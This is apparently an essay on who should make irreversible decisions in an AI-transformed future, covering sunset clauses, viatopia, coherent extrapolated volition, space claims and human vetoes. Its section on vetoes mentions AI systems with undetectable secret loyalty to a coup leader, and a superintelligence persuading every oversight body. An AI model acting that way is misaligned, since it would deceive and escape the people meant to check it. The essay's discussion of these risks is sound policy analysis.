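MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. This matters most where change is difficult. In a town that requires a two-thirds majority for any decision, a system that only 40 per cent of residents support would keep its powers under an ordinary law, which stands until repealed, because the other 60 per cent are too few to repeal it. If the law had an expiry date, the system would lose its powers unless two-thirds voted to renew them.

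Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living generation. MacAskill's case for temporary arrangements rests more on ignorance. He thinks they are especially suitable where nobody yet knows what the right decision is, as with the rights of AIs and the use of space.

The length of the term is harder to choose for machines. A system that thinks 1,000 times as fast as people would have the equivalent of 20,000 years to prepare for a vote 20 years away. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead end after a certain amount of computation, but if the term were 20 years at that system's pace, the residents would have to vote about once a week.

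Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, is a precedent for starting with a temporary arrangement. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. This is evidence that people accept an arrangement more readily if it will end, but it doesn't show that they could take power back from a far more capable partner.

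Dependence could make the right to refuse renewal useless. After 20 years, perhaps nobody in the town would know how to run the waterworks, and voting out the system would leave the town without running water. A town that wanted a real choice would have to keep an alternative ready, such as trained staff or a second system, and test it from time to time. This would cost money every year and look wasteful as long as the first system worked well.

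### Several regimes in place of one

In a world with many governments, people can turn to another when one fails. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets and democracy as the best institutions even for an interstellar civilization. They imagine planets that largely govern themselves within layers of federation, with weaker requirements at the layers that cover more planets. They also note that a well-known argument that lock-in is dangerous assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. No institution in history has fitted that description, and elections, separated powers and individual rights all make it harder for one to form.

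Whether several regimes are safer than one depends on how far their mistakes spread. Imagine ten regimes, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of making a terrible and permanent mistake this century. If a mistake harms only the regime that makes it, the chance that all ten make one is one in ten billion, compared with one in ten for a single world government. But if any one regime can ruin things for everybody, for example by seizing most of the resources in space, the chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent. The freedom to leave and the variety of regimes protect people against local mistakes, but preventing mistakes that affect everybody requires some agreement among the regimes.

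### Delay, and a place to wait

MacAskill would like governments to agree to put off decisions about space. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that captured it could outgrow all its rivals without attacking anyone. Nearly all other usable resources lie outside the solar system, and he fears that the rule for dividing them will be "seizers keepers". Governments could ban large claims, require international approval or just develop norms against them. The restrictions could wait until they were needed, for example when the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. An easy first step would be to include a clause in any new space law making travel beyond the solar system, or ownership there, conditional on international agreement. He thinks such a clause might meet little opposition now. If governments wait until settlement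 looks imminent, they may have only a few years to agree on rules.

MacAskill later proposed a purpose for delay. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as a society that is not yet ideal but is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody knows what that future would look like. He compares it to lost walkers climbing to higher ground before they know where to go. He expects later generations to find any utopia chosen now abhorrent. Solving only the most urgent problem each time would leave people with no way to decide between, say, speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom. A viatopia would have wealth, knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe, which are useful for almost any future. It would also keep a wide variety of futures possible and help people reflect on their values. An earlier version of the idea, which he promoted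 with the philosopher Toby Ord, was the "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which humanity would debate what a good life is before acting on the answer.

His provisional list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these structures, so a viatopia would close off at least the option of abolishing it.

Goldstein and Salib quote a formal definition by which a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome. They object that a small, well-meaning group that ended democracy could meet that standard. If the best outcome is worth 100, the threshold is 50. A junta with a 60 per cent chance of reaching the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of producing nothing has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies, while a democracy certain to produce 45 does not. MacAskill plainly doesn't want a junta, since preventing autocracy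 is the first proposal in his 2025 essay. But a definition based on outcomes can't guarantee people the last word, because a society could be on track for a wonderful future without its people having any say in it.

### Acting on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence work out what humanity would decide after growing wiser. The paper begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and handed him box A would be doing what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the term "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

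He then applies the idea to everyone. The system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where these wishes agree. A strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent.

Three things make a prediction of what a person would want less reliable. "Spread" means she might go either way. "Muddle" means her wishes contradict each other, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if she had one but would complain if she didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person she is now. All three should weaken the case for pushing people towards an outcome more than they weaken the case for preventing one. If humanity's distant successors would probably adore cheesecake for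 reasons nobody today could follow, that is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. Where humanity's course depends on decisions it hasn't yet made, the system should leave the options open and wait.

Yudkowsky revised part of this before finishing the essay. If the system had to seek compromise from the start, people might never be able to remove that requirement, because they would have to compromise on how to remove it. He therefore treated his rules about agreement as features of a world people might like to live in, rather than requirements for the starting program. The program's main task is to determine what should replace it, which might be a legislature, another kind of AI or an orderly shutdown.

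He also explained why the system shouldn't simply give each person what that person wants. A collective process can later decide to let everyone go their own way. But if the system begins by serving each person separately, nobody can change the rules for how their wishes interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules right for all time. For example, an infant's present wishes don't include becoming an adult, so a machine that extrapolated only those wishes might turn her into something no parent would recognize.

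Yudkowsky thought people would still have the last word, because the system would never hand humanity's future to an outside authority, and direct voting would take over as people's decisions came to match their volitions. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he also denied that the designers would be imposing their own values, though he had conceded in 2004 that their choice of starting point could matter enormously. He warned against believing a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests, but he exempted the machine from this warning because humans are bad at such predictions and too fond of meddling. That exemption is reasonable only if somebody can check that the machine is better, and the people whose wishes it predicts are in a poor position to do so. Berlin's objection to rulers who speak for a person's "true" self also applies here.

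### Carlsmith's doubts about steering

Yudkowsky's plan assumes that a good future is unlikely unless someone steers towards it. Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined this assumption in his 2024 essay series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. Someone who thinks nature is indifferent to human welfare won't rely on nature to produce a good future. If she also thinks an intelligent agent can have any goal, she won't rely on intelligence either. Competition is no better, because it favours anyone who sacrifices something good for more power. Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, concluded that humanity must install "a Gardener over the entire universe".

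Carlsmith finds much of this plausible but is uneasy about where it leads. A person who wanted to fill the universe with happiness would have the same reason to take everything as the machine people fear would turn the universe into paperclips. That would include other people's bodies, since their atoms could be put to better use. In a lecture on the essays, Carlsmith added that the argument also gives people reason to fear each other's values. If a slightly wrong set of values becomes disastrous when a superintelligence pursues it to the limit, the small differences between a woman's values and her mother's might be disastrous too. Human values may converge on reflection, but he knew of no argument that established this. If they don't, coherent extrapolated volition has little to act on. Yudkowsky wanted the system to fail safely in that case, which would leave humanity without the protection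 he hoped the system would provide.

Carlsmith recommends older habits of living with people who want different things. He imagines a law-abiding sect whose members fill their garages with paperclips. Their neighbours may think this wastes metal, but under liberal tolerance they should leave the sect alone. Carlsmith calls the wish to interfere a "meddling preference". This tolerance does not extend to torturing a child, or a digital mind that can suffer, in a private garage. He also accepts some influence over what future people value, if it comes through debate rather than brainwashing.

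Carlsmith warns against overcorrecting. A grizzly bear killed and ate Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who had approached the bears with great gentleness. People also ended smallpox by refusing to accept it. So Carlsmith gives no general rule for how much to steer, and he doesn't say which dangers would justify a Gardener. His distinction between someone's own affairs and everyone's still helps in deciding which options a society may close.

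### Claiming a distant galaxy

Keeping humanity's options open can mean taking options away from individuals. Suppose the town of 1,000 adults is all of humanity and can reach ten unclaimed galaxies. It could settle each galaxy, mine it, leave it wild or set it aside for newcomers, which makes 4¹⁰ possible plans, or 20 bits. If any adult can permanently claim a galaxy and decide its use, each claim removes 2 bits from what the town can decide, and after ten claims the town has no decisions left to make about the galaxies.

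Simply adding up individual choices overstates how much choice a ban on claims would remove, because each claim is possible only if others hold back, and at most ten people could ever succeed. Each adult could have claimed any of ten galaxies for any of four uses, or none, which makes 41 outcomes, or about 5.4 bits. For 1,000 adults, the ban would seem to remove about 5,400 bits to protect 20. This sum has the same fault as the one for Cohen's prisoners with their single key.

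The town could avoid choosing by leasing things that are nearby. Someone could mine an asteroid for 50 years and then return what was left. A galaxy is too far away for this to work. If a ship leaves at 99 per cent of the speed of light and the town sends a recall message a year later, the message reaches the ship a century after it left, and works only if the ship still obeys. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. By the time anyone complained about how the claimant had used the galaxy, billions of people with their own claims might live there.

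Goldstein and Salib would let people own resources in space, even if the first to arrive got them. They argue that common ownership weakens the incentive to put resources to good use, and that dividing ownership among everyone lets a single holdout block a project. They add that first owners rarely keep their advantage, because trade moves resources to those who value them most and high prices encourage substitutes. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today.

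This argument is good for mines and factories but weaker for galaxies, because trade can change who owns a galaxy but can't restore one that its owner has used up. Goldstein and Salib also rely on governments to break up companies that grow too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil, but no court could enforce such an order millions of light years away.

By Carlsmith's distinction, banning claims on an unclaimed galaxy needn't be meddling, since the galaxy belongs to nobody. Interfering with people who had already settled there would be much harder to justify, so objections should be raised before the settlers leave.

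### Who may close an option?

If a single ship can defeat a ban, enforcing it requires an authority able to stop every ship. An authority that strong might be the dominant institution that Goldstein and Salib hope will never form, and it could close everyone else's options while claiming to protect them. Its powers would therefore have to be narrow. For example, it might inspect launches but have no say over how people live at home. It should also be unable to claim anything itself, because whoever is most powerful today has a selfish reason to make others wait.

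Each possible decision-maker has a weakness. The engineers who build the system have no special right to decide for everyone. Today's voters have a better claim, but they would also be deciding for people not yet born and perhaps for digital minds. A superintelligence may foresee the consequences best, but if it decides alone, people no longer have the last word.

Because no judge is clearly entitled to make a permanent decision, it makes sense to require less agreement for a temporary one. A majority might be enough to ban claims for 20 years, since the next generation can lift the ban. Permission to claim a galaxy for ever should need much wider agreement, because nobody can take it back. Yudkowsky's system has a similar bias, since it blocks actions more readily than it approves them.

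The bias can harm people. A woman of 25 who longs to leave may still be waiting at 85 because voters renewed a ban three times, each thinking it was temporary. People could also extend the reasoning to having a child or founding a religion, which are irreversible too and may change the future more than a mining claim does. To protect private life, a society could limit the principle to acts that permanently take something irreplaceable from everyone else. People would disagree about which acts those are, but they could argue about them in public and revise the list.

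### The case against a human veto

People might use a veto badly. Yudkowsky considered letting a "Last Judge" look at the future his system would produce and answer yes or no. That one person's answer would be humanity's only direct say. It also raises the question of whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Many would have been horrified by interracial marriage, and some abolitionists might even have wondered whether ending slavery was wise if it led to that. He expects any good future to contain something that would horrify people today.

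A veto that each generation can reconsider avoids the worst of this, because a mistaken veto only delays an improvement, while a bad change, once approved, may be permanent. But if a reform would save a million lives a year, delaying it for five years would result in five million preventable deaths. That is a reason to reserve the veto for basic rules and irreversible acts, and to approve new medicines through a quicker process.

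A few people might also capture the veto. MacAskill draws on an analysis of AI-enabled coups, in which AI systems could be loyal to one leader or have a secret loyalty that nobody can detect. He proposes that AI should refuse to help with coups, that governments should buy military systems from several providers, and that companies should limit what even their senior executives can access. Dividing the veto also helps. Suppose five bodies share it and decide by majority. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, there is about a 0.9 per cent chance that corrupt bodies control the result. Their failures would not be independent if one superintelligence could persuade all five, so they would need advisers that don't share its aims.

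The objection that voters wouldn't understand what they were ratifying is the hardest to answer. Goldstein and Salib reply that democracy only requires voters to notice when things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, not to recognize the best policy in advance. They think this ability to remove rulers becomes more valuable as the future becomes less predictable and bad rulers live longer. The reply works for a tax or a school system, where voters can try a policy and drop it. It fails for decisions about the galaxy, because by the time anyone notices a mistake, it will be too late to reverse it by voting. For such decisions, people have to understand the consequences before they vote, even if that means waiting.

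Better advice would help people keep the last word. MacAskill wants citizens to have their own superintelligent advisers. He also wants an outside agency to rate AI models on whether they improve people's understanding, including whether they avoid statements that are true but misleading. Yudkowsky thought a good future would have few enough rules for a person to learn them all. A society could make that a condition of ratification, refusing any basic rule its citizens couldn't explain to one another, even if it would work better than a simpler one.

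Citizens' votes may also lose power if the government no longer needs their labour. Goldstein and Salib answer that the theory of "rentier states", which ignore their people because they live on oil money, applies to governments whose income comes from abroad. If citizens own the machines at home, they can threaten to stop production or withhold taxes. If one company owns them all, the majority can vote to take its profits. Both replies depend on the police and the army still obeying whoever wins the election.

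### The promises of 2026

Executives at the companies building these systems have begun to say who should decide. OpenAI has promised to put human control before superintelligence, Meta's head of AI has rejected handing over control, and Mark Zuckerberg has called for computing power to serve individual people's goals. A company that broke one of these public commitments would lose some trust, but a statement alone gives voters no way to enforce it, and the executives who made it can change their minds.

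OpenAI's promise also depends on a judgement about when building a system would mean giving up control. If the company makes that judgement itself, the public has no veto. MacAskill points out that if one project's superintelligence did nearly all the world's work, that project would decide what happened next, even if it chose to give power back. A promise to keep humanity in control therefore doesn't settle which humans would be in control or how the rest could overrule them.

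Governments could bind the companies by law, but a country that did so alone might fear falling behind. MacAskill thinks the United States and China could still restrain each other. Neither government would welcome an economy that doubled every six months, and each would probably find out if the other cheated. One could limit how many power stations it builds each year, and keep the limit only if the other did the same.
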